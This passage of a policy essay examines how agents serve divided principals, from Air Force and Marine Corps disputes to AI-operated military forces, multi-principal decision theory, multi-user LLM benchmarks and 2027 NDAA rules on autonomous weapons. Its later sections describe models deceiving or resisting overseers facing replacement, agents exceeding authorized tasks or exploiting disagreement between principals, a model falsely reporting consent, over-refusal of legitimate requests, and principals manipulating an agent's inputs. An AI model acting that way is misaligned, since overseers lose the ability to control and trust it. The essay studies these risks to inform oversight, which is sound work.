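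The first dispute concerned the A-10, an attack plane built to support troops on the ground. Automatic budget cuts in 2013 led General Mark Welsh, the Air Force chief of staff, to propose retiring the whole fleet. The Air Force expected to save $4.2 billion by fiscal year 2019 and wanted to spend the money on the newer F-35. President Obama supported the plan. Thirty-three members of the armed services and appropriations committees, most of them from states or districts with Air Force bases, wrote to the Pentagon to oppose it, and Congress banned the retirement in its annual defence authorization act. The ban was specific, took effect at once and was renewed every year, which left the Air Force almost no freedom in how it complied.

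In the second dispute, the Air Force wanted to keep military space operations for itself. Representative Mike Rogers proposed a separate service for space in 2017, but most of Congress objected to the extra cost and bureaucracy. President Trump took up the idea in March 2018. He had no power to create a service, so he set up a combatant command for space and ordered the Pentagon to plan the service. Congress changed its position and created the Space Force in December 2019. The seven-page law limited staff and money but left most other questions open. Although the Air Force had lost the dispute, it still had a large say in how to build the new service.

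The third dispute began in 1991, when Representative Patricia Schroeder proposed repealing the law that barred women from flying the Air Force's combat aircraft. Three of the four service chiefs opposed making women eligible for combat, while by Harnly's account General Merrill McPeak of the Air Force supported it. Congress repealed the ban that December, but the new law only allowed the services to give women combat assignments. President George H. W. Bush, who disliked the change, asked for a commission, which recommended keeping women out of combat. The Pentagon then refused to assign women to combat units. In 1992 the Air Force began training women to fly fighters and bombers, but it had to keep them on as instructors until President Clinton opened combat aviation to women in 1993.

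A longer version of the study, Harnly (2024), in *More Isn’t Always Better*, scores the Air Force's latitude at each stage.

| Dispute | Latitude over the decision | Latitude in carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the A-10 | Less | Less |
| Creating the Space Force | Less | More |
| Women in combat aviation | More | More |

The Air Force gained latitude in only three of the six outcomes, so Harnly concludes that divided principals do not reliably free an agent. Her main explanation is that the standard claim assumes both principals share authority over the agent, whereas the Constitution often gives one of them the power to settle a particular question. The president's support did not help Welsh because Congress controlled the money. Together, the seven factors Harnly considered, including party differences and the interests of particular states, predicted two of the six outcomes correctly,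 two incorrectly, and gave mixed predictions for the other two. Predictions based on whether one principal held sole authority were right for five of the six. The exception was the vote to repeal the flying ban, where Congress alone had the power to decide but happened to agree with the Air Force.

She also found that an agent does not always want discretion. Once Congress had sided with the Air Force on women pilots, a law requiring combat assignments would have served the Air Force better than the permissive one Congress passed, which let the Pentagon take back in practice what Congress had granted.

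### What the Air Force cases can support

Harnly's scores partly measure whether the Air Force got its way rather than whether it was free to act. If Congress already wants what the Air Force recommends, the service gets its way without having any latitude. The score for carrying out the repeal is even more doubtful, because the vague law gave latitude to the president and the defence secretary, who used it to stop the Air Force from doing what it wanted. Without the two scores for women in combat aviation, the only clear gain left is the Air Force's role in building the Space Force.

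That would weaken the standard claim further, but the Space Force dispute also offers it some support. The Air Force kept its space mission while Trump and Congress disagreed and lost it only after they agreed, as the spatial model predicts for an agent that wants to keep what it has.

The president's power to veto a defence authorization act also makes sole authority less clear-cut. Obama objected to the ban on retiring the A-10, but Congress prevailed, partly because it could attach the ban to a bill he needed. A veto would have held up a whole year's defence legislation over one aircraft, so he signed the bill.

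Three cases cannot show how often divided principals give an agent more freedom, especially since Harnly chose two that seemed to contradict the standard claim and one that seemed to fit it. All three concern one service, and none involves command in battle. Harnly is an Air Force officer who had been an aide to both of the chiefs of staff who lost the arguments over the A-10 and the Space Force, so she probably knew well what the service wanted, but she was not a detached observer. The A-10 ban also did not last, and by 2024 the Air Force had begun retiring the planes.

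### Many committees, one White House

Civilian agencies allow a much broader comparison. The commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks urged Congress to give one committee in each chamber responsibility for homeland security. Congress instead left 108 committees and subcommittees overseeing the new Department of Homeland Security. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, asked whether having so many overseers makes Congress stronger or weaker. They surveyed federal executives in 2007 and 2008, when a Republican president faced a Democratic Congress. About a third of the 6,690 executives they approached replied, from 128 agencies and bureaus.

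The executives rated how much influence the White House and congressional committees each had over their agency's policies, and estimated how many committees actively oversaw it. Subtracting the Congress rating from the White House rating gave a score from −4, where Congress dominates completely, to +4, where the White House does. When an agency's average rose from one or two committees to three or four, its score moved about 0.2 points towards the White House. Going from no committees to nine or more was like Congress's influence dropping from "a good bit" to "some" while the White House kept "a good bit".

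Agencies differ in many ways, so Clinton and colleagues also compared executives within the same agency. In the Defense Department, for example, those working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff or the Missile Defense Agency reported seven or eight committees on average, while those in less visible parts, such as the Defense Logistics Agency, reported three or four. The pattern held within agencies but was only about a third as strong. It also held after they adjusted for how many policy areas an agency covered, its political leaning and its importance to President Bush's agenda. Bush probably did not cause the extra oversight by interfering more, because the rules of each chamber largely fix which committees oversee which agencies, and the survey showed little sign that growing White House involvement brought in more committees.

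Disagreement among committees does not seem to be the main reason. For 30 agencies, Clinton and colleagues could estimate the political positions of the agency's career executives and the committees overseeing it. In 25 of them, at least one committee was to the agency's left and at least one to its right. The spatial model implies that such an agency is well protected. Yet the political distance between committees had no detectable effect on the balance of influence, while the number of committees did. Clinton and colleagues call this evidence weak, because nearly every agency had both many committees and committees that disagreed. It fits the simpler explanations that a larger group finds it harder to organize a response, and that each member would rather leave the work to the others, as Gailmard argued about audits.

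The survey measured what executives believed during one Congress and included no question about how free agencies were to act as they liked. Congress could have lost influence relative to the president without any agency gaining freedom. Clinton and colleagues cite Andrew Whitford's *The Pursuit of Political Control by Multiple Principals* (2005) among the works suggesting that Congress's internal divisions put it at a disadvantage against a president who can speak for his whole branch. The dispute over women pilots ended in a similar way, with Congress leaving a question open and the other principal settling it before the agent could.

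An agency's own strength can help it resist control as much as disputes among its overseers can. B. Dan Wood's 1988 study, *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, tracked how vigorously the Environmental Protection Agency enforced clean air rules from 1977 to 1985, before and after Ronald Reagan became president. Wood found that elected politicians had limited influence when the agency had substantial resources and was eager to use them. Such an agency may be able to resist even a single overseer.

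### How the Marine Corps saved itself

The US Marine Corps more clearly used one principal against another. In 1946 President Truman supported a bill to merge the army and navy departments. The Marines' leaders feared that the merged department would reduce the Corps to small, lightly armed units, since General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, had proposed in secret papers limiting Marine units to the size of a regiment. The Marine commandant, General Alexander Vandegrift, told the Senate Naval Affairs Committee that the bill threatened the Corps with extinction. The bill died that year. When Congress did unify the services in 1947, Marine officers worked quietly with sympathetic members of the House, and the new law spelled out the Corps' missions.

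The law did not set the Corps' size, and by June 1950 budget cuts had reduced it to about 75,000 people. That August Truman complained in a letter to a congressman that the Marines had "a propaganda machine that is almost equal to Stalin's". The letter became public while Marines were fighting in Korea, and he had to apologize. In 1952 Congress required the Corps to keep at least three combat divisions and three air wings, and gave the commandant a voice among the Joint Chiefs on matters that concerned the Marines. A president who wants a smaller Corps still has to persuade Congress to change that law.

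The Marines and General MacArthur both appealed to Congress over Truman's head, but only the Marines succeeded. Truman could dismiss a general by himself, but he needed Congress to rewrite the Corps' missions once they were in a statute. The Marines were also defending something that already existed, so in 1946 they only needed Congress to block a change and could ask for more later. The law that protects the three divisions from a president also restricts the Corps, because it prevents a commandant from replacing them with something else.

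### Rivals under the same civilians

Competition between armed services is the reverse of divided oversight, because several agents compete for the approval of the same principals. A principal who cannot judge a weapon can then learn about it from a rival service that would lose money if he bought it.

A 1949 dispute over the B-36, the Air Force's long-range bomber, is an example of a service exploiting divided oversight. In April, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson cancelled a giant aircraft carrier, the *United States*, five days after work on its keel began. Naval officers believed that the bomber was taking their place in the plans for nuclear war. An anonymous document then reached members of Congress, alleging corruption in the purchase of the B-36. The House Armed Services Committee investigated and found no evidence of corruption, and a civilian official in the Navy department admitted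 writing the document.

In October the committee held a second round of hearings, at which admirals argued that enemy fighters could shoot the bomber down and that the country relied too heavily on atomic bombing. Air Force leaders defended both the aircraft and the strategy. Legislators heard a serious professional argument about nuclear war that they wouldn't have heard if they had relied on each service to criticize itself. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the Navy, lost his post for taking part. The committee objected but couldn't save him, because the president had the power to remove him. Congress could still protect the Navy's interests, and the service got its large carriers after the Korean War began.

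Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist at MIT, has argued that civilians should encourage this kind of competition. Each service knows the others' weaknesses and has a reason to expose them. Competition also produces alternatives. The Navy's Polaris programme, which Sapolsky studied in detail, put nuclear missiles on submarines, where they were much harder to destroy than bombers on an airfield. If the services settle their differences in private and present a joint recommendation, civilians may never learn which options the services discarded.

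Competition between services can have large drawbacks. In the 1950s taxpayers paid for two missiles with a similar range and purpose, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter. Rivals have a reason to expose each other's failures, but also to exaggerate them and to hide their own, and the false allegations about the B-36 took up weeks of Congress's time. Rivals can also coordinate badly, as the Army and Navy did in Hawaii before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Competition therefore helps principals most when they are choosing what to buy and have time to check the rivals' claims.

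### Rival forces and coups

Many rulers divide their forces for a different reason, to protect themselves from a coup. *Counterbalancing* means keeping presidential guards, militarized police or militias outside the regular army's command so that they can resist the army. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin examined security forces in 110 countries over fifty years and found that coups were less likely to succeed where rulers counterbalanced the army.

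In Singh's explanation of coups, soldiers join whichever side they expect to win. In Kenya in August 1982, air force rebels seized the national radio station and announced that they had taken power. The army and a paramilitary police unit put the revolt down within a day. A force with its own commanders and reasons to resist makes it harder for plotters to convince everyone that they have already won.

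De Bruin also found that counterbalancing can provoke the coups it is meant to defeat, because regular officers resent losing money and status to a rival force. If the rival force fights back, a failed coup can turn into a civil war. A ruler who sets up such a force therefore takes a risk at the start in return for better protection later.

The evidence only partly supports splitting an AI-operated force into rival parts. Two drone forces from different suppliers, with separate commanders and codes, might deter a plotter who controlled one of them, but not if both ran on the same underlying model. The guards in De Bruin's study usually answer to the ruler, so they protect him from the army but don't stop him from violating the constitution. To guard against the ruler, part of the force would have to answer to someone else, an arrangement closer to Madison's state militias. This would increase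 the danger that a political dispute becomes a war between two automated forces.

### Which agents gained

Services and officers gained most when the principal who opposed them could not correct them without another principal's help. This was true of the Marines once the law protected them, and of the Air Force while the president and Congress disagreed about space. MacArthur and Denfeld had the same number of principals, but the president could remove them himself.

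The agent also needed either to be defending the status quo or to have an ally with the power to change it. The Air Force needed permission to retire the A-10, and its ally, the president, couldn't grant it. An ally also has to control the stage at which the outcome is decided. Congress could repeal the ban on women in combat aviation, but it could not stop the Pentagon from keeping women out of combat units unless it made the assignments compulsory.

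These cases come from American politics, and several depend on an interpretation of what a service wanted, so they don't show how often agents profit from divided control. They suggest that the risk varies within the same force. It is small for targets that a president can change with an order, and larger for software or legal limits that only both branches together can change. Before an AI-operated force enters service, one determined principal could block it, as with the plan to retire the A-10. Once it is in service, it is the status quo, as the Marine Corps was in 1946, and anyone who wants to change it has to build a coalition.

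## How an AI agent would serve principals who disagree

The Marine officers who lobbied Congress wanted to save their service, and Admiral Denfeld risked his career by taking part in the B-36 hearings. An AI system may have no service to save or career to lose, so findings about officials may not apply to it. The usual ways of controlling human agents may also fail. Employers use incentives, monitoring and penalties, but in *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) thinks all three may not work on AI agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret.

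Unlike an admiral's supervisors, an AI agent's developers can try to build in a rule for weighing its principals' wishes. The agent might then reconcile those wishes honestly, by a rule all the principals have accepted. It might also lose track of whose orders count and follow the wrong ones, or exploit the principals' disagreement by doing whatever it prefers among the things they cannot agree to undo. From outside, all three could look like a force that obeys one principal and ignores another.

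### Principals who share the same beliefs

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that describes the honest case. It uses *utility*, a number that measures how much a principal values an outcome. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. If the principals agree on how likely each outcome is, a Pareto-optimal agent acts as if it maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that never change.

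Suppose a drone force has three plans for patrolling a strait. The first is worth 10 to the president and 0 to the legislature, the second is worth 6 and 7, and the third is worth 0 and 10. With equal weights, the plans score 5, 6.5 and 5, so the force picks the second plan, the compromise. With weights of 0.8 for the president and 0.2 for the legislature, they score 8, 6.2 and 2, so it picks the first plan, the president's favourite.

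Either choice is Pareto-optimal, so fairness depends on the weights, which the principals have to negotiate, and on how they measure utility. If the president doubles every number he reports, the effect is the same as doubling his weight. But once the principals have settled both, the agent normally has only one correct choice.

### Principals who expect different things

Fixed weights no longer work when the principals hold different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows this with an example in which Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them when the cake arrives. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

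If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27 (0.9 × 30), so both prefer this bet. If both had thought the colours equally likely, each would have expected only 15 from the bet and preferred to split.

A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. If Alice has more than two thirds of the weight, it gives her the cake whatever the colour, and if she has less than one third, it gives the cake to Bob. If her share is in between, it splits the cake.

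Critch and Russell's theorem describes what a Pareto-optimal agent does instead. At each step it chooses the action that maximizes

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁(action) + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂(action)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights the principals agreed on at the start. P₁(observations) is the probability the first principal's original beliefs assigned to everything the agent has since observed, taking the agent's own actions as given. E₁(action) is the utility the first principal would expect from the action after updating those beliefs on the same observations. The agent therefore uses each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal, and it shifts weight toward the principal whose beliefs better predicted its observations. When the principals have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are equal, so the weights stay in the same proportion and the formula reduces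 to Harsanyi's.

Suppose a hawkish president and a dovish legislature share a drone force and start with equal weights. The president thinks a rival country is preparing to attack and gives a probability of 0.8 that its warships will leave port on any given night. The legislature gives 0.2, and both treat the nights as independent. If the ships leave on the first night, the weights become 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1 in the president's favour. If they leave again on the second night, the ratio becomes 16 to 1. If they stay in port that night instead, it returns to 1 to 1.

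These shifts can change what the force does. Suppose staying in port has a utility of 0 for both principals, moving the drones forward has a utility of 1 for the president and -2 for the legislature, and a first strike has a utility of 2 for the president and -10 for the legislature. Suppose also that these utilities stay fixed as the signals arrive, so that only the weights change. Each total in the table is the president's utility multiplied by his weight, plus the legislature's utility.

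| President's weight against the legislature's | Stay in port | Move forward | Strike first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | −1 | −8 |
| 4 to 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 16 to 1 | 0 | 14 | 22 |

After two nights, the force would start a war that the legislature considers disastrous, under a rule the legislature had accepted. It accepted the rule because, before the first night, each side expected its own share of the weight to rise from 50% to 68% by morning (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%). Critch and Russell hoped that deals of this kind would persuade rival nations to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own.

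### Living with a lost bet

Under this rule, control passes to the better forecaster, even on questions that have little to do with forecasting. A president who predicts ship movements well gains more say over how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Constitutions do not give officials more power for predicting well. The twenty-three senators who voted against authorizing the Iraq war in 2002 gained no extra votes when inspectors later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

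The rule also penalizes overconfidence. If the legislature had called the ships' departure impossible, the legislature's weight would have fallen to zero on the first night, and no later observation could have restored it.

The principal who loses a bet will want to renegotiate, and the winner has no reason to agree. Critch and Russell warn that such a deal can succeed only if the principals remain willing to uphold it after the agent has settled their bets. They assume the principals choose the policy once. They leave the case in which the principals keep active control over the system for later work. A legislature whose share of the weight in the agent's decisions has fallen to a seventeenth still controls the whole budget. Newly elected members may also feel no duty to honour a bet their predecessors made.

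The principals could limit the damage by agreeing on a minimum weight for each of them. If neither principal's weight could fall below a quarter, the ratio would never exceed 3 to 1, and the force in the example would move forward but would not strike. Each side would expect to win less from the bet, but the loser would have less reason to break the deal. The rule would still improve on an ordinary agreement between divided principals, because the force could change its conduct in response to events without a new vote.

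Each side also has a reason to shape what the agent sees. Suppose the ships leave port on two nights out of four. The ratio should end at 1 to 1, because the two quiet nights cancel the other two. But if the president controls the sensors and withholds the reports of quiet nights, the agent will calculate 16 to 1. He could also send a destroyer close to the rival's coast and let the agent record the ships that come out to meet it. Reports that repeat each other should do less harm, because the formula uses the probability of all the observations together. If both principals expect a second report to copy the first, it does not change the weights.

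The theorem shows which policies would be Pareto-optimal, but it doesn't show that anyone can build an agent that follows one. It assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. Politicians often conceal what they believe, and few could state a probability for every signal a drone might detect. A real agent would have to infer its principals' beliefs and preferences from what they say and do.

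### Exaggerating to a machine that learns

In an *assistance game*, an AI agent helps a person whose goals it must infer from that person's behaviour. With only one person, both benefit if the agent learns those goals correctly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that try to maximize the total utility of several people, each of whom cares only about his own utility. Each person may then gain by misleading the agent about his goals.

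Suppose a force learns its engagement rules by averaging the settings its principals demonstrate in exercises, on the earlier scale from 0 to 100. The president again wants 30 and the legislature 70, so honest demonstrations produce 50. If the legislature demonstrates 100, the average rises to 65. The president can bring it back to 50 by demonstrating 0, but then neither demonstration shows what that principal wants. Exaggeration can also change the result. If the legislature wanted only 40, honest demonstrations would produce 35, but it could get 40 by demonstrating 80 while the president demonstrates 0.

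Fickinger and colleagues tested this incentive in a simulated grid of 30 squares with two people and a robot. A program searched for the demonstration that would serve the second person best. The second person did best by being honest when the first wanted something they both valued, but did better with a misleading demonstration when the first wanted only something the second did not value at all. The incentive to mislead therefore depended on how far apart the principals' preferences were, as an agent's latitude does in the spatial model.

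No rule can remove this temptation in every case. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that, if people may rank the outcomes in any order, a rule that never rewards dishonesty must either limit the choice to two outcomes or let one person decide. A rule that uses chance can also pick at random among rules of roughly these two kinds. A decision to halt or continue has only two outcomes, so it avoids the problem, but choosing a full set of engagement rules does not.

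There is an exception when all the options lie on one scale and each principal prefers settings closer to its ideal. If the force always adopts the lower of the two settings, as under the asymmetric authority rule, the president gets 30 by asking for 30, and the legislature cannot raise it by asking for 100. This is an argument for the asymmetric rule that doesn't depend on error rates. But a follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), argues that preferences about real tasks are usually too complicated to fit on such a scale.

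One proposal is for the agent to learn people's preferences from actions that have consequences for the person who takes them. In one example, three people vote among three options and the most popular wins. If the vote affects only the final choice, a voter has a reason to mislead under a third of possible preferences. If the voter also has to live with his own pick, and cares about that as much as about the final choice, the share falls to a ninth.

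An agent would therefore learn more about a president's wishes from operations he had to answer for than from war games, where he can act tough without consequences. However, an AI-operated force might leave him with less to answer for even in real operations, because fewer soldiers would die.

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from tweets, and pranksters got it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours by sending it extreme tweets. The pranksters had no authority over Tay, but a principal could use the same method on a military system by flooding it with extreme examples.

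### Agents that lose track of whose orders count

Language models have mostly learned from conversations with one user at a time. To study how one model serves several people whose wishes conflict, *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on three kinds of invented workplace tasks. In the first, each user has an authority level from 1 to 10. A chief executive might order work on a new product to stop while an engineer asks to continue. The model must decide which requests to accept, giving priority to higher rank and the company's overall goals, then carry out the ones it accepts.

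Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the best model at choosing between requests, scoring 97 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both accepting the wrong requests and refusing the right ones. Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored about 94, GPT-5.2 scored 57 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97. Formatting may explain some of that variation, since badly formatted answers earned nothing. Even so, an armed force could not assume that a software upgrade would preserve how its machines ranked their principals.

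Conflict between users' requests also made models worse at carrying them out. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, followed instructions correctly 86% of the time when requests were compatible and 62% when they conflicted. Accuracy fell less for stronger models, from 94% to 87% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 94% to 91% for GLM-5.3, the best model overall.

The second task tested whether models would give confidential information only to people entitled to it, which matters when a president and a legislature have different rights to see military secrets. Claude Sonnet 5 protected the information 99.7% of the time in the first round of conversation but only 91.1% by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything, but it satisfied only about 60% of legitimate requests, which a congressional committee with a legal right to a document would consider obstruction.

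The third task was to schedule a meeting, with everyone's availability counting equally. GLM-5.3 did best, failing a fifth of the time. One older model, Llama 3 70B, announced that everyone had agreed to a time after one participant had said it was impossible. If an AI system collecting consents for an escalation made the same mistake, it could start a war without the consent the law requires.

All three tasks involve people with real claims on the same agent, so they test conflict between principals and not just loyalty to one. But the benchmark specifies how to settle each conflict. The first task ranks the users, the second lists who may see what, and the third calls for a solution that suits every required participant. None of them gives a model incompatible orders from two principals of equal rank. That is the situation of the robots in Forethought's scenario, which had to obey both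 the law and the head of state.

### Moving the ranking outside the model

If the principals are ranked, ordinary software can enforce the ranking more reliably than a language model can. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) used two of the same tasks and put a conventional program around the model. The program looks up each user's rank and permissions before the model sees anything. It then handles each user in a separate conversation, so that one user cannot insert instructions into another's, and checks every answer before sending it. The table gives the percentage of instructions each model followed correctly.

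| Model family | Compatible requests, model alone | Conflicting requests, model alone | Conflicting requests, with the outside program |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 87 | 97 |
| Qwen | 91 | 85 | 96 |
| Gemini | 83 | 58 | 92 |
| GPT | 42 | 31 | 78 |

The program also stopped every leak of confidential information in the tests. It helped the weakest model most, which suggests that much of the failure under conflict came from confusion that a clear external rule could reduce.

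The approach would probably work less well in an army than these scores suggest. The instructions were mechanical, such as ending an answer with a particular phrase, and the program flagged any that the model had broken so that it could try again. The same kind of test produced both this feedback and the score. No comparable test can confirm that a drone used as little force as it could.

The program also gives each user a single rank, whereas the American Constitution ranks the president and Congress differently by subject. Software could store a ranking by subject, with the president first on targets and Congress first on money. Harnly's Air Force cases suggest that this would settle many disputes, since the principal with sole authority usually prevailed. Where the Constitution doesn't settle who ranks first, the programmers would have no ranking to enter.

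### Loyalty to one side

Other recent experiments involve several parties but only one principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests an agent that represents one person in dealings with an outsider. For example, the agent sells a used car for an owner who wants $15,000 but would secretly accept $12,000, while the buyer flatters it, threatens to leave and asks for the lowest price. The agent fails if it reveals the secret, gives in to the buyer or refuses the owner's reasonable requests. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that handle phone disputes for customers.

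Nine of the 13 models tested failed in at most a fifth of cases. Three failed in more than half, nearly always because they refused legitimate requests. Better instructions and further training reduced either leaks or refusals but increased the other. *Loyal Agents* (2026) introduces a much larger set of 10,298 cases, covering bargaining, complaints, financial advice and other situations in which an outsider might exploit or manipulate an agent.

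An agent could do well on both tests and still serve divided principals badly. If an executive agency deployed it, the agent might treat a congressional investigator as an outsider trying to extract secrets, like the buyer of the used car. It would then withhold facts that Congress was entitled to, and this would count as loyalty under the tests. Somebody has to specify who a military system's principals are before it is trained to be loyal.

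Alternatively, each principal could have its own loyal agent. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) proposes rules for agents that belong to different people and work on the same files or plans. Each agent announces what it intends to do before acting, a coordinator checks for overlaps, and people settle the conflicts that the agents cannot. When three agents reviewed code together under these rules, they spent about 3 seconds on coordination, compared with about 69 seconds under a procedure that went through a human one step at a time.

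A legislature could use such an agent to examine the president's plans as quickly as his own systems produced them. But if nobody settles a conflict in time, the rules freeze the disputed part of the work. A freeze is harmless for a shared file, but it could get troops killed if it stops the drones covering their retreat. These experiments also do not show how one agent would behave under two rival principals, because the design avoids that situation.

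### Telling exploitation from confusion

The evidence that an AI agent would deliberately exploit divided principals is indirect. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that economists' theories about disloyal employees apply to AI agents that have private information and goals of their own. An AI agent often has private information because its supervisor cannot see everything it has read or how it reached its decision. As evidence of separate goals, they cite simulations in which models deceived or acted against their overseers, sometimes after the models learned that they were about to be replaced.

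Events outside the laboratory are also concerning. In 2026 AI developers and outside evaluators reported that some advanced agents did not reliably stay within the limits of their authorized tasks. An agent that exceeds its authority under one principal might well do so under two. But exceeding a limit is different from exploiting a disagreement between two principals. None of the experiments described here gave an agent both rival principals of equal standing and something of its own to gain.

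Researchers could test this directly on the engagement scale by training an agent to prefer a setting of 60, telling it that the president wants 30 and the legislature 70, and requiring both to agree before anyone corrects it. A confused agent would probably err on both sides of its principals' wishes, including at settings such as 10 or 90 that both would want to reverse. An agent exploiting the disagreement would settle near 60. If retrained to prefer 90, it should stop near 70, as the spatial model predicts. An honest agent would choose according to the agreed weights, and its choices would stay the same when its own preference changed.

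The principals could also compare the agent's messages, if each had access to what it told the other. A confused agent might give them inconsistent accounts, but an agent exploiting their disagreement would have a reason to tell the president and the legislature each that only the other stood in the way. Without that access, a legislature that had lost an honest bet about warships might wrongly conclude that the agent had taken the president's side. If the agent really had taken his side, the legislature might blame its own forecasts instead.

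## What divided governments write into law

A legislature that distrusts the president can write its own instructions for an agent into law. Some political scientists expect divided governments to write detailed limits, because the legislature fears how the executive will use any freedom it gets. Others expect vague compromises, because a law needs the consent of people who want different things. The developers of an AI-operated force would have to fill every gap those compromises left.

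### Distrust and detail

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran predict that divided governments will write detailed limits on agencies into law. Congress can write a policy itself, which takes time and expertise, or leave it to an agency, whose leaders may choose something Congress dislikes. The more the president and Congress disagree on policy, the more Congress risks by delegating.

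A study of 257 major American laws from 1947 to 1992 found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when the other party held the presidency. The study measured discretion as the share of a law's main provisions that let the executive decide something, reduced in proportion to how many of 14 kinds of procedural limit the law contained, such as deadlines, reporting requirements and spending caps. For example, a law that delegates power in half of its main provisions and contains seven of the 14 limits scores 25%.

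In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan compared laws by word count, assuming that a longer law on the same subject gives officials more precise instructions. In the mid-1990s, American state legislatures facing a governor from the other party wrote longer laws on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, but mainly where they had the professional capacity to do so. Among more than 4,000 labour laws from 19 parliamentary democracies, those written under minority and coalition governments were longer than those written under single-party majorities. A legislature without its own AI experts may therefore distrust the executive and still write a vague law.

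### Vetoes and split enforcement

Craig Volden's *A Formal Model of the Politics of Delegation in a Separation of Powers System* (2002) presents a mathematical model in which the president can veto laws that limit an agency's discretion, meaning the range of policies it may choose. A president who would lose from tight limits can reject them, so disagreement between the president and the legislature does not always reduce discretion, and an agency that already has wide discretion may keep it.

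As with expiry dates, the result depends on what happens if no law passes. A president will veto new limits if the drones already follow the rules he wants, but he may accept limits if the drones cannot operate without a new law.

*Divided Government and the Fragmentation of American Law* (2016), by Sean Farhang and Miranda Yaver, measures how widely Congress spread the work of carrying out major regulatory laws among separate bodies from 1947 to 2008. Congress spread the work much more widely under divided government, and also when the majority was unsure of staying in power. Farhang and Yaver consider this a deliberate strategy, because a president finds it harder to control several bodies than one. But the bodies may also interpret an undefined term differently.

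These findings are easier to reconcile than the predictions, because a law can be long, set many deadlines and name several enforcers yet leave its central term undefined. Researchers who rely on word counts or lists of procedures can miss this, and can even mistake loosening for control. For example, one section of the House's 2027 defence bill would abolish about 40 reporting requirements, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), but a word count would treat that section as extra detail.

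How detailed the limits can be also depends on who disagrees. A legislature united against the executive can write detailed limits if it has enough votes or leverage to overcome a veto. When the people whose votes a bill needs disagree, they can write precise limits only where they agree, as Tsebelis argued. The studies by Epstein and O'Halloran and by Farhang and Yaver cover only laws that passed, so they omit limits that a threatened veto kept out.

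This suggests that divided principals will write detailed rules for military AI about records, tests and reports, but vague ones about how much a machine may decide.

### The defence bills for 2027

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets policy for the American armed forces. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress when the committees wrote the 2027 bills, so the government was not formally divided. But most Senate bills need 60 of 100 votes to proceed, so a minority of 41 can block them. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

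Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that Section 1524 of the House bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09. The new policy would need procedures to identify who is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. The Pentagon would also have to set metrics for matters such as the degree of "human involvement", according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026). The bill also proposes a trial of technology to verify which human authorized a "consequential action", as the list of sections in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows. Such technology might identify who approved a strike without showing how carefully that person considered it.

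The Senate committee's bill is much more detailed. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, stop it and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The weapon would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a ban that members of both parties proposed in 2023.

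The Senate text reuses the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to limit how much a machine may decide. It would forbid lethal force without such judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). As predicted, the text combines detailed procedure with a vague central rule. However, the Pentagon wrote the phrase without Congress, so divided control did not create the vagueness. Congress may have found it the easiest wording to accept.

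The Senate provisions largely follow a bill that two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on 8 June. They also borrow from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the provisions into the committee's draft. The table compares the defence bills with three other Democratic bills that MeriTalk summarized.

| Proposal | Rule on lethal force | Other controls |
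|---|---|---|
| House bill, section 1524 | Pentagon policy must identify who authorizes, supervises and terminates force | Metrics for human involvement |
| Senate committee bill | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with means to intervene | Target records, testing, a repository of incidents |
| Adam Schiff's HALO Act | A designated human commander keeps ultimate authority | A new review after significant changes to the AI; whistleblower protection |
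| Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Restricts fully autonomous weapons | Senior approval for "high-consequence actions"; no AI in nuclear targeting |
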